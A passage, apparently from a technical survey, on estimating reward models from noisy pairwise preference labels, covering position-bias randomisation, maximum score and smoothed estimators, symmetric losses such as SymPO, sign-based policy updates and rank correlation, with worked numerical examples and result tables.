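Randomising which response annotators see first can restore the median assumption when they favour one position. Let $s$ be the bonus that the first position adds to a response's perceived reward, and let $K$ be the cumulative distribution function of the noise on a pair of responses A and B. If A's true reward exceeds B's by $\Delta$, annotators choose A with probability $K(\Delta+s)$ when A appears first and $K(\Delta-s)$ when it appears second. With a fair coin flip for the order, the probability is

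$$p=\tfrac12 K(\Delta+s)+\tfrac12 K(\Delta-s).$$

If the noise is symmetric around zero, $K(-s)=1-K(s)$, so $p$ is one half when $\Delta=0$. Since $K$ is increasing, $p$ is above one half when A is better and below it when A is worse. In the example above, a response better by 0.2 wins 64.7% of the time in first position and 44.9% in second, for an average of 54.8%.

The argument still works if $K$ and $s$ differ from pair to pair. If they are the same for every pair, the common-link assumption also holds, with the average as the new link.

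That average is generally not logistic, even if $K$ is. Kallus uses averages of this form as the non-logistic links in his experiments. In the most extreme case in his synthetic experiment, $K(t)=\sigma(4t)$ and $s=1.5$, so a response that is better by 0.5 wins only 50.9% of the time, compared with 88.1% when $s=0$. Randomisation removes the bias in such cases, but most labels on close pairs still reflect position rather than quality.

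The noise is symmetric if the errors on the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution. It can be asymmetric if annotators occasionally overrate a long technical answer by a wide margin but never a short one. Suppose the noise has median zero but $K(0.5)=0.8$ and $K(-0.5)=0.4$. With a position bonus of 0.5, A would beat an equally good B 80% of the time in the favoured position and 40% of the time in the other, so it would win 60% of comparisons when the order is randomised.

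The order of the responses has to be randomised before annotators see them. If one model's answers always appeared first, annotators chose them too often, and shuffling the columns of the finished dataset doesn't change those choices.

### What the median assumption identifies

Under the median assumption, the labels show only which response in each pair is better. We can therefore order any two responses that annotators compare directly or that are connected by a chain of such results, as when A beats B and B beats C. But we can't distinguish the true rewards in the three-response example (2, 1.9 and 0) from the fitted scores (2, 0.1 and 0), because both give the same winner on every pair.

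Kallus points out that the median assumption cannot determine the reward up to scale if the class of reward functions is flexible enough to stretch some reward differences and shrink others without changing any signs. He still sees value in matching the signs, because the resulting policy is optimal for some reward with the right ordering.

Linear rewards are much less flexible, so signs can reveal their direction. Suppose reward depends on accuracy and politeness, and being polite is worth $b$ points of accuracy. Annotators prefer the polite response until its accuracy deficit reaches $b$, then prefer the other response. If accuracy varies continuously, we can find $b$ from the deficit at which they switch.

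Manski's 1985 condition generalises this. The feature differences must not all satisfy one linear equation, and at least one feature with a nonzero weight must vary continuously over the whole real line, whatever the values of the other features. The wide range matters because if politeness is worth three points and accuracy never differs by more than one, the polite response always wins. The labels then show only that $b$ is at least 1. *Estimating Semi-parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models using Cyclic Monotonicity* (2016) proves a related result for choices repeated over time, where some weights are impossible to identify if one feature's changes take only finitely many values and all other features are bounded.

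A language model's internal features are bounded, so they don't meet Manski's condition, but a weaker condition can suffice for comparisons, namely that the feature differences have positive density everywhere in some small region around zero. Any two different reward directions disagree about the sign of the reward difference on a wedge that starts at zero. This wedge overlaps the region, so the directions disagree on some pairs, and unlimited labels would reveal which direction is right. The argument fails for yes-or-no features, such as whether a response refuses the request.

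### Discrete features

If accuracy comes only in whole points, the labels can at best place $b$ in an interval. Suppose $b$ is actually 1.7 and the noise is logistic. A polite response then wins 66.8% of the time when it is one point less accurate and 42.6% of the time when it is two points less accurate. Under the median assumption, these rates imply only that $b$ is between 1 and 2, and more labels won't narrow that interval.

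The common-link assumption helps a little if the display order is random. The polite response wins 66.8% of the time in the one-point case, and the impolite one wins 57.4% of the time in the two-point case. The reward difference must be larger in the first case, so $b-1>2-b$, which means $b$ is above 1.5. No other comparison of win rates narrows the interval. *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) likewise notes that when all features are discrete, point identification fails even if the noise is independent of the features.

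*Binary choice models with discrete regressors* (Komarova, 2013) derives the tightest possible bounds on each weight under the median assumption. These bounds may be all a developer needs, because if every value within them ranks a new pair the same way, the order of that pair is known. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2025) uses the same assumption to build a classifier for discrete features, replacing the usual difficult search with two linear programs.

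Exact ties constrain the reward weights unusually tightly. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, analyse a design with two kinds of observation. In preference data, every pair would compare a response that has citations with one that doesn't. The response with citations would also be more accurate in most pairs, and clearer in the rest. Suppose the weight on clarity is fixed at 1. If annotators split evenly on both kinds of pair, citations must have a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 1. If they prefer the response with citations on both, the labels give only two inequalities, which many weights satisfy.

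Maximum score, the usual estimator under the median assumption, does not use this information, because a tied pair contributes the same expected score whichever response the model ranks higher. In a real sample, the labels for such a pair almost never split exactly evenly, so which response the estimate favors depends on chance, however many labels there are. Khan and colleagues prove that, in the limit, weights compatible with the label probabilities are always in the estimated set, apart from boundary cases, while other weights are in it at most half the time. Their estimator keeps the weights that would be in this set more than half the time. Exact ties between responses with different features are probably rare in preference data, so this matters less for reward models than for the elections they study.

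### What the common-link assumption adds

If every pair has the same link function, annotators' win rates also rank the pairs by reward difference. In the three-response example, B beats C more often than A beats B under the true rewards but less often under the fitted scores, so the labels can distinguish the true rewards from the fitted scores. With the same link, we can also order some responses that annotators never compare directly, though not A and B in the previous section's four-item example.

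With enough variety in the pairs, the labels determine the reward up to scale, even when the reward is a neural network. This follows from Kallus's additivity argument in the previous section, which needs at least three possible responses to a prompt. With only two, cubing every reward difference would keep all the pairs in the same order, and a different link could give the same label probabilities. With three, cubing fails because reward differences have to add up. If the first response beats the second by 1 and the second beats the third by 1, the first beats the third by 2. Cubing turns these differences into 1, 1 and 8, which no reward can produce.

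Sampling pairs independently from one model makes all three pairs among three responses possible, so no annotator has to rank the three at once. The argument also requires differences that fill a continuous range, so the whole-point accuracy scores above still leave an interval.

Predicting win rates on new pairs requires the most. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. How often they would prefer A to C depends on the assumption:

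| Assumption | Share choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| Logistic link | 69.2% |
| Common link with $F(0)=\tfrac12$ | more than 60% |
| Median assumption | more than 50% |
| Each annotator has a consistent ranking | 20% to 100% |

In the last row, annotators may have entirely different rankings. The 60% who rank A above B and the 60% who rank B above C must overlap by at least 20% of annotators, so at least 20% rank A above C. Everyone else could rank C above A. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for estimating such bounds for choice sets that are missing from the data. It shows that if the data impose $r$ restrictions, a population with at most $r+2$ types of preference can produce any value within the bounds. The 20% lower bound here requires three types.

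### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the true ordering, a property they call order consistency. They propose judging a model by how often its predicted order agrees with the labels. They assume that the chance of a correct label is at least one half and rises with the size of the reward difference. This is the common-link assumption with a symmetric link.

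With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the argument needs only the median assumption. Maximising agreement with the labels then means predicting the more popular response in each pair, which is the better response under that assumption.

The paper's formal guarantee is much more demanding. It applies to a model that disagrees with the labels on at most a share $\delta\epsilon$ of pairs, with $\epsilon$ below 0.15. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the model must match at least 99.5% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. The model is then guaranteed to order at least 70% of pairs correctly, minus $\kappa$. Adding the two error rates gives a better bound, 96.8% minus $\kappa$. Neither bound is much use for typical preference data. In the paper's default simulations, 28% to 30% of labels are wrong, so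 no model can be expected to match more than about 72% of them.

Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler way to train a reward model. They label each response as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that response alone, and use the classifier's logit as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against its usual opponents. Under the common-link assumption, that win rate ranks responses correctly if all responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, as in a round robin. Otherwise, a mediocre response that faces only weak opponents can win more often than a good one that faces strong ones. They prove that, with logistic noise, the logit is at least the Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that the logit ranks responses correctly.

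The experiments comparing the methods included more than 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 5,000 to 40,000 labels. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators and also scored the results. For each test prompt, the fitted reward model selected the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry fit, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry fit did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

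The simulated label noise in these experiments was always logistic, so the Bradley-Terry model's noise assumption was correct in every run. The results are therefore not evidence that classifiers cope better with a wrong link. Sun and colleagues suggest that classifiers did well because a response's average win rate varies less than its chance of beating a particular opponent and is therefore easier to learn. They used one untuned configuration for each type of model, so tuning might change the comparison.

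Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the reward models, mostly when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. But the simulated annotator could score any response to any prompt, and people may find it harder to compare answers to unrelated questions. Choosing the best of 500 responses tests only the ordering, so the experiments don't show whether a classifier's scores have the right relative sizes for training a policy.

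## Fitting the ordering by maximum score

Maximum score picks the reward that predicts the most labels correctly. It needs only the median assumption, so it allows the noise to differ from pair to pair. But its estimates converge slowly, the usual confidence intervals don't apply, and the best reward is hard to compute. Most later work on the method reduces these problems by smoothing the criterion.

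### The criterion

For a linear reward with weights $b$, maximum score maximises the share of labels that the predicted order matches:

$$A_n(b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\operatorname{sign}(b\cdot x_i)=2y_i-1\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature difference in pair $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Doubling $b$ doesn't change the sign of any $b\cdot x_i$, so the scale of $b$ has to be fixed, for example by giving it length 1. Manski's 1985 version instead averages $(y_i-\tfrac12)\,\mathbf 1\{b\cdot x_i>0\}$, which has the same maximisers, ties aside.

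To see why this works, take a pair on which annotators choose the first response with probability $p$. A reward that ranks the first response higher matches the label with probability $p$, and one that ranks the second higher matches it with probability $1-p$. The best prediction is therefore the response that wins more than half the time. Under the median assumption, that is the response with the higher true reward. The true reward makes the best prediction on every pair at once, so no other reward has a higher expected score. Any other weights $b$ lose

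$$A(\beta)-A(b)=\mathbb E\big[\,|2p(x)-1|\;\mathbf 1\{b \text{ misorders } x\}\big].$$

The argument doesn't use linearity, so it also holds for a neural reward model.

In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to both B and C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time, which makes the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly rank B first. If annotators compare each pair once, the correct order A, B, C matches 2.01 of the three labels on average, and B, A, C matches 1.99, so maximum score finds the correct order with enough data. But it would take about 10,000 labels comparing A and B for the gap between the two orders to reach two standard errors.

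### Nine comparisons by hand

Suppose again that politeness is worth $b$ points of accuracy, and each pair contains a polite response and a blunt but more accurate one. Annotators label nine pairs:

| Accuracy deficit of the polite response | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | polite | polite | blunt | polite | polite | blunt | polite | blunt | blunt |

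A candidate $b$ predicts that the polite response wins whenever its deficit is below $b$. With $b=1$, the first two predictions are right, and so are the predictions for the four pairs where the annotator chose the blunt response, for a total of six. The other values give:

| Value of $b$ | 0.3–0.8 | 0.8–1.1 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.5–1.8 | 1.8–2.2 | 2.2–2.6 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.0–3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
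| Labels matched | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Any value between 1.8 and 2.2 or between 2.6 and 3.0 achieves the best score, seven, and can serve as the estimate. The Bradley-Terry fit gives a single value, about 2.1. The score is flat between jumps, so a search algorithm can't use its slope to find the maximum. An algorithm that only tries nearby values could stop at 1, where the score has a lower peak.

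If we add a tenth pair where the polite response is 10 points less accurate and the annotator picks it by mistake, the best score is still seven, for the same values of $b$. But the Bradley-Terry fit now gives accuracy a negative weight. Maximum score counts the mistake as one mismatch, however obvious the right choice was, while the logistic loss penalises it in proportion to the fitted difference.

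### The cube-root rate

With more data, the flat stretches get shorter, but the estimate converges more slowly than a Bradley-Terry estimate. Suppose the deficits are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the true $b$ is 2 and the noise is logistic. A candidate value of $2+d$ misorders the pairs with deficits between 2 and $2+d$, which are a share $d/4$ of all pairs. Because these pairs are close to ties, the share of annotators choosing the better response exceeds the share choosing the worse one by only about $d/4$ on average. The expected loss is therefore about $(d/4)(d/4) = d^2/16$.

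The true value and the candidate make the same prediction on all other pairs, so only about $nd/4$ labels decide between them. Each of these labels adds a match to one candidate or the other. The difference in matches therefore has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{nd/4}$, or $\sqrt{d/(4n)}$ as a share of all labels. The data can't reliably rule out an error $d$ until the expected loss is as large as this noise:

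$$\frac{d^2}{16}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{4n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=4\,n^{-1/3}.$$

With 1,000 labels, $d$ is 0.4. The two values then give different predictions for about 100 of the labels. The true value matches 10 more labels than the other on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 10. Halving the error to 0.2 takes 8,000 labels.

The log-likelihood doesn't have this problem, because a small change in $b$ changes each pair's contribution only slightly. The noise is then about $d/\sqrt n$, and setting it equal to a loss of order $d^2$ gives the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

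Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, made this argument rigorous for a class of estimators that includes maximum score. Aouad and colleagues follow the same two steps to bound the error in finite samples. The exponent in their bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but the constants do. The constants also get worse when few pairs have small feature differences, as may well happen with thousands of features.

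### Confidence intervals

The estimator converges at the cube-root rate, and its limiting distribution isn't normal. Kim and Pollard show that the estimation error, multiplied by $n^{1/3}$, behaves in the limit like the location of the highest point of a random curve, the sum of Gaussian noise and a downward parabola. In the politeness example with 1,000 labels, 95% of estimates would fall within 0.40 of the true value. To calculate such a range for real data, we would first have to estimate how many pairs are near a tie and how quickly the choice probabilities change there.

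The bootstrap normally makes such calculations unnecessary. It resamples the observed labels with replacement, refits the model to each new dataset and uses the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty. But Abrevaya and Huang showed in 2005 that the standard bootstrap is invalid for maximum score, as Chen, Gao and Wen recount in *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators* (2025).

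The bootstrap fails here because it treats the observed data as the whole population. The expected score in the real population falls smoothly away from its peak, but the score in the observed data falls in jumps, which are as large as the fall itself within $n^{-1/3}$ of the peak. The resampled datasets have the same jumps, so the spread of their estimates doesn't match the estimator's true sampling distribution, even with more data.

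Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa repair the bootstrap in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, a 2017 preprint published in 2020. They keep the resampling noise but replace the jagged fall with a parabola. If $A_n^*$ is the score in a resampled dataset and $\hat b$ the original estimate, each bootstrap estimate maximises

$$A_n^*(b)-A_n(b)-\tfrac12\,(b-\hat b)^\top \hat V\,(b-\hat b).$$

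The matrix $\hat V$ estimates the curvature of the expected score, which is 1/8 in the politeness example. One way to compute $\hat V$ is to take the second derivative of a smoothed version of the score.

Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011), in *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator*, instead simulate new data from a smooth model of the choices. In their simulations, this method outperformed other bootstrap schemes, including one that uses resamples smaller than the original dataset.

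With a very large dataset, another option is to split the labels into groups, estimate $b$ in each group and average the estimates. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* shows that the average converges faster than a single estimate from all the data and has a normal limit, as long as the number of groups doesn't grow too quickly. With $S$ groups, each estimate has an error of order $(n/S)^{-1/3}$, and averaging divides the random part by $\sqrt S$. This leaves an error of order $n^{-1/3}S^{-1/6}$, so 64 groups would halve the error. But averaging doesn't reduce bias, which makes up most of the error when there are too many groups.

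All these intervals are for the weights of a linear reward. For a neural reward model, it's more practical to put an interval on the share of held-out labels it matches, which is an ordinary proportion.

### Smoothing the step

Horowitz proposed in 1992 to replace the jump in the score with a smooth curve $K$ that rises from 0 to 1, and to maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(2y_i-1)\,K\!\left(\frac{b\cdot x_i}{h}\right).$$

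The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the rise. Pairs with a predicted difference much larger than $h$ count almost fully, as in the original score. Pairs closer to a tie count partially, so a small change in $b$ changes the score gradually.

Smoothing introduces a bias of order $h^s$, where $s$ measures how smooth the choice probabilities and the distribution of features are. The bias arises because win rates may rise faster on one side of a tie than on the other. The noise is of order $1/\sqrt{nh}$, since only about $nh$ pairs are close enough to a tie to be informative. The two are equal when

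$$h\propto n^{-1/(2s+1)},\qquad\text{which gives an error of order } n^{-s/(2s+1)}.$$

With $s=2$ the rate is $n^{-2/5}$, so halving the error takes 5.7 times as many labels, compared with 8 times for the original estimator. With $s=4$, halving the error takes 4.8 times as many. An ordinary sigmoid only achieves $n^{-2/5}$, however smooth the problem is. A faster rate requires a curve that goes slightly below 0 and above 1.

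The smoothed estimator also has a normal limit, and Horowitz later showed that the bootstrap works for it. But with the bandwidth that minimises the error, the bias is as large as the noise, so an interval centred on the estimate contains the true value too rarely. We can either estimate the bias and subtract it or use a smaller bandwidth and accept a wider interval.

The formula gives only the rate at which the bandwidth should shrink. With $s=2$, going from 1,000 to 100,000 labels divides the bandwidth by 2.5. The constant depends on the bias and variance, which are unknown, but a first fit with a provisional bandwidth can estimate them.

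Chen and colleagues note that no estimator can improve on Horowitz's rate in the worst case under his smoothness conditions. Reaching $n^{-1/2}$, the subject of *Root-$n$ Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (2026), therefore requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

### The ReLU version

Chen and colleagues smooth the problem in a different way, using the function $[t]_+=\max(t,0)$, which machine learning calls a rectified linear unit or ReLU. They first estimate $g(x)=p(x)-\tfrac12$, the amount by which the first response's win rate exceeds one half, with a flexible regression of the labels on the feature differences. They then choose $b$, with length 1, to maximise the average of

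$$\big[\,g(x)-[-b\cdot x]_+\big]_+ +\big[-g(x)-[b\cdot x]_+\big]_+ .$$

If the first response in a pair wins 70% of the time, $g$ is 0.2. The pair contributes 0.2 if $b$ ranks the first response higher, 0.15 if $b$ ranks it lower by 0.05, and nothing if $b$ ranks it lower by 0.2 or more. No pair can contribute more than $|g|$. Under the median assumption, the true direction achieves this maximum on every pair, so it maximises the criterion.

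Unlike the original score, this criterion slopes towards the right answer when a pair is slightly misordered. But it is flat for badly misordered pairs, so gradient methods can still get stuck.

The estimator matches Horowitz's rate and has a normal limit, with a first-stage bandwidth that also shrinks like $n^{-1/(2s+1)}$. Estimating $g$ with many features does not slow convergence, because errors in $g$ matter only for pairs with zero reward difference, and averaging over those pairs cancels much of the error. The proof does, however, require $s$ to exceed the number of features, which is reasonable for three features but not for the thousands in a language model's internal state.

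A neural network can also implement the method. One part of the network predicts $g$, and a final layer compares the sign of this prediction with the sign of $b\cdot x$. The layer leaves the prediction unchanged if the signs agree and otherwise moves it towards zero by up to $|b\cdot x|$. Training the whole network to predict the labels then favours weights $b$ that give $b\cdot x$ the right sign. Chen and colleagues train the first part alone, then $b$ alone, then both together. Their theory covers fitting $g$ first and $b$ second, if the estimate of $g$ is accurate enough, but not joint training.

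They test three versions on 1,000 simulated datasets with three features and logistic noise. The typical (root-mean-square) angle between the estimated and true directions, calculated from the cosines they report, was:

| First stage | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 6.2° | 4.9° |
| Neural network | 8.3° | 4.9° |
| Neural network, trained jointly with $b$ | 10.0° | 5.2° |

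By the usual large-sample formula, a Bradley-Terry fit would be off by about 5° and 2°, so the weaker assumption loses accuracy when the noise really is logistic. With five times the data, the kernel version improved by a factor of only 1.3. Even the cube-root rate implies 1.7, so tuning or optimisation errors may have limited it. The simulations use only logistic noise and don't include the original or smoothed estimator, so they don't show that the ReLU version is more accurate in practice.

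### A recipe for neural reward models

Finding the exact maximum of the score is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Aouad and colleagues, who call maximum score the sign estimator, approximate it by replacing the step with a sigmoid. In the notation used for the logistic loss, each pair then costs

$$\sigma\big(-\lambda\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big),$$

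where $\lambda$ is the steepness. As $\lambda$ grows, the cost approaches 0 for a correctly ordered pair and 1 for a misordered one. This is Horowitz's smoothing with $h=1/\lambda$.

Training is hard if the sigmoid is steep from the start. With $\lambda=15$, a pair with a score difference of 1 has a gradient of about 0.000005, so almost every pair that isn't near a tie would have little effect on training. With $\lambda=1$, the gradient is 0.2. Aouad and colleagues therefore begin at 1 and multiply $\lambda$ by 1.02 until it reaches 15, which takes 137 increases. They use stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the Bradley-Terry fit. They find that the higher rate works well because the loss is bounded.

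They fitted only a linear reward on features from a frozen language model. When a whole network is trained, it can make the sigmoid steep too early by inflating its scores, because multiplying all scores by 15 has the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 15. Dividing the score differences by their standard deviation in each batch prevents this. With that scaling, and with the unknown constant set to 1, Horowitz's rule for $s=2$ gives a final steepness of about 7 for 20,000 labels and 11 for 200,000. These are rough starting points for tuning.

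Training can end at a poor local optimum, so it's worth running it several times from different starting points and keeping the run that matches the most held-out labels. One run should start from the Bradley-Terry fit, which is quick to compute and often a good approximation. Only the pairs that two runs order differently affect the comparison between them. If two runs disagree on 400 of 5,000 held-out pairs, the difference in their number of matches has a standard deviation of at most 20, or 0.4 percentage points.

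Held-out agreement is easy to misread, however, because even the true reward may match only about 70% of labels. Agreement also changes little near the best reward. In the politeness example, overestimating $b$ by 20% lowers agreement by only one percentage point.

### Convex substitutes

Replacing the sigmoid with a convex loss avoids poor local optima when the reward is linear. However, as Aouad and colleagues point out, the most common convex choice, the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(z)$, gives the Bradley-Terry fit again. Here $z$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Making the loss steeper by replacing $z$ with $\lambda z$ only divides the fitted rewards by $\lambda$, which leaves their order unchanged.

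The usual defence of convex losses is a property called classification calibration. If a model can assign any score to every pair, minimising a calibrated loss gives each score the right sign. The logistic loss is calibrated because the score that minimises it in expectation is the logit of the pair's choice probability, which is positive exactly when the first response wins more than half the time. So it is fine for a flexible classifier that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner.

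A reward model is more constrained because its score for each pair must be the difference between two rewards. It can match all the logits only if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Otherwise the fit trades off errors across pairs and may get some signs wrong. The logistic loss is still justified in the special cases described earlier, such as a round robin with a common link.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that fails for the logistic loss. The theorem states that minimising any calibrated loss gives a reward with the correct order if the median assumption holds and every pair can occur in the data. The three responses with win rates of 51%, 51% and 99% meet both conditions, yet the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks B first. The proof assumes that the best reward minimises the loss on every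 pair, which is generally false for the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss avoids this problem because multiplying the true reward by a large enough constant brings every pair's loss as close to its minimum as we like.

### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues' main proposal is to use a symmetric loss, one for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, with $K=1$. Suppose that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. If a reward's expected loss on clean labels is $R$, its expected loss on flipped labels is $K-R$, so on the noisy data it is

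$$(1-\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon(K-R)=(1-2\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon K.$$

This increases with $R$, so the reward that is best on noisy labels is also best on clean ones. The logistic loss does not guarantee this, because $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ grows with $|z|$.

They extend the result to annotators who make more mistakes when the second response is better than when the first is. If the display order is random, every pair is equally likely to have either error rate, so the argument works with their average. If one model's answers always come first, the error rate depends on which model gave the better answer. The noisy loss then gives more weight to pairs with fewer errors, which may change the best reward.

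A constant flip rate is a much stronger assumption than the median assumption. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators probably make more mistakes when the two responses are similar. They guarantee that the resulting policy improves on the reference model, but note that this guarantee applies only with unlimited data.

Their first experiment uses pairs of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward. They generate 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model and then flip some of them at random. The table shows how often the fitted reward ranked the larger digit higher on test pairs:

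| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

The ramp loss is a sigmoid made of straight lines. The unhinged loss, $1-z$, is both symmetric and convex, but it depends on the labels only through each response's wins minus its losses. In the example with A, B and C, it would favour B, as the Bradley-Terry fit does.

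The sigmoid loss's advantage here is more likely to come from discouraging the network from memorising wrong labels during 100 passes through the data than from avoiding a wrong link. The loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the current scores. Random flips turn the logistic link into another common link, $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)$, but if the images are paired at random, a flexible Bradley-Terry fit would still order them correctly with unlimited data. Discouraging memorisation is useful in practice, but it is a different benefit from robustness to an unknown link.

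For language models, Nishimori and colleagues replace the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one and call the result SymPO. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often its answers were more helpful than reference answers:

| Method | Anthropic HH, no flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
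|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| SymPO with sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss did better throughout, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the added noise was exactly the kind the theory covers. An earlier method, ROPO, uses a loss that mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. That loss did about as well as SymPO on the first dataset but was 2.3 points behind on the second with 40% of labels flipped.

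SymPO keeps the steepness fixed during training instead of raising it. The penalty weight, 0.1 in these experiments, acts as the steepness on the log-probability ratios. Fixing the steepness makes training easier but makes SymPO only a rough approximation of maximum score.

### Updating a policy from votes

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses the signs of preferences to improve a policy without fitting a reward to a dataset. At each step, the algorithm adds a small random vector $\mu v$ to the policy's parameters, where $\mu$ sets the size of the change, and generates behaviour from both the original and altered policies. Annotators compare $N$ pairs of batches, with each pair containing one batch of $D$ samples from each policy. If the altered policy wins the majority vote, the parameters move in the direction $v$. Otherwise they move in the direction $-v$. On average, these steps improve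 the policy, because a small change in direction $v$ helps when $v$ points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the link function, but Zhang and Ying assume that it is symmetric, smooth and the same for every comparison, with a positive slope at zero. They also assume that annotators judge batches by their average reward. This matters because a majority vote on single samples can favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second has an average reward of −1.1, but with a logistic link it wins 66% of single comparisons. In large batches, the second policy's average is usually close to −1.1, so the first policy wins the majority vote.

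Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the average reward is zero, which may not be the best policy. With $T$ steps, $k$ policy parameters and behaviour of length $H$, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen step is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$\sqrt k\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right).$$

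Here $F'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at zero, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the smallest difference in average reward that comparing batches of size $D$ can reliably detect. This threshold shrinks at least as fast as $D^{-1/2}$. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many votes per step, and halving the bound on the third takes batches 16 times as large. The factor $\sqrt k$ makes the guarantee uninformative for a language model with billions of parameters.

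The experiments use two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and simulated preferences with either a logistic or a linear link. ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying, also compares a policy with altered versions of itself but uses an assumed logistic link to estimate the size of the reward difference. Average final rewards over 50 runs were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
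|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points when the link changed from logistic to linear, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. But every method used $N=1$ and $D=1$, so the experiment didn't test majority voting. If each comparison also produced only one vote, ZPG's estimated reward difference could take only two values, one for a win and one for a loss. With a symmetric link, ZPG's steps would then differ from Sign-SZPO's only in length, and the gap between the methods might reflect step size rather than the wrong link.

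## Fitting by rank correlation across pairs

Maximum score checks only whether a reward ranks the preferred response higher in each pair. The rank correlation estimator also compares pairs with each other. If the first response won in one pair and lost in another, the first response's reward minus the second's should be larger in the pair where the first won. This uses more of the information in the labels, and the estimates converge at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, but the method requires the common-link assumption.

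### The criterion

Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, proposed the method for a family of models that includes binary choice. For a linear reward with weights $b$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1\{y_i>y_j\}\,\mathbf 1\{b\cdot x_i>b\cdot x_j\},$$

where $x_i$ is again the feature difference in pair $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the first response won. A term counts only if the first response won in pair $i$ and lost in pair $j$. Matzkin, in *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, replaced the weighted sum with a flexible set of increasing, concave functions, and the criterion works for a neural reward model too.

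Dividing the count by the number of win-loss combinations, instead of by $n(n-1)$, gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure for classifiers. The classifier here predicts a win whenever the reward difference exceeds a threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve plots the share of actual wins above it against the share of actual losses above it. The area underneath is the probability that a random win has a larger predicted difference than a random loss.

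Here are two candidate rewards on four labelled pairs:

| Pair | First response | Difference under reward 1 | Difference under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | won | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | lost | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | lost | −1.0 | −1.0 |

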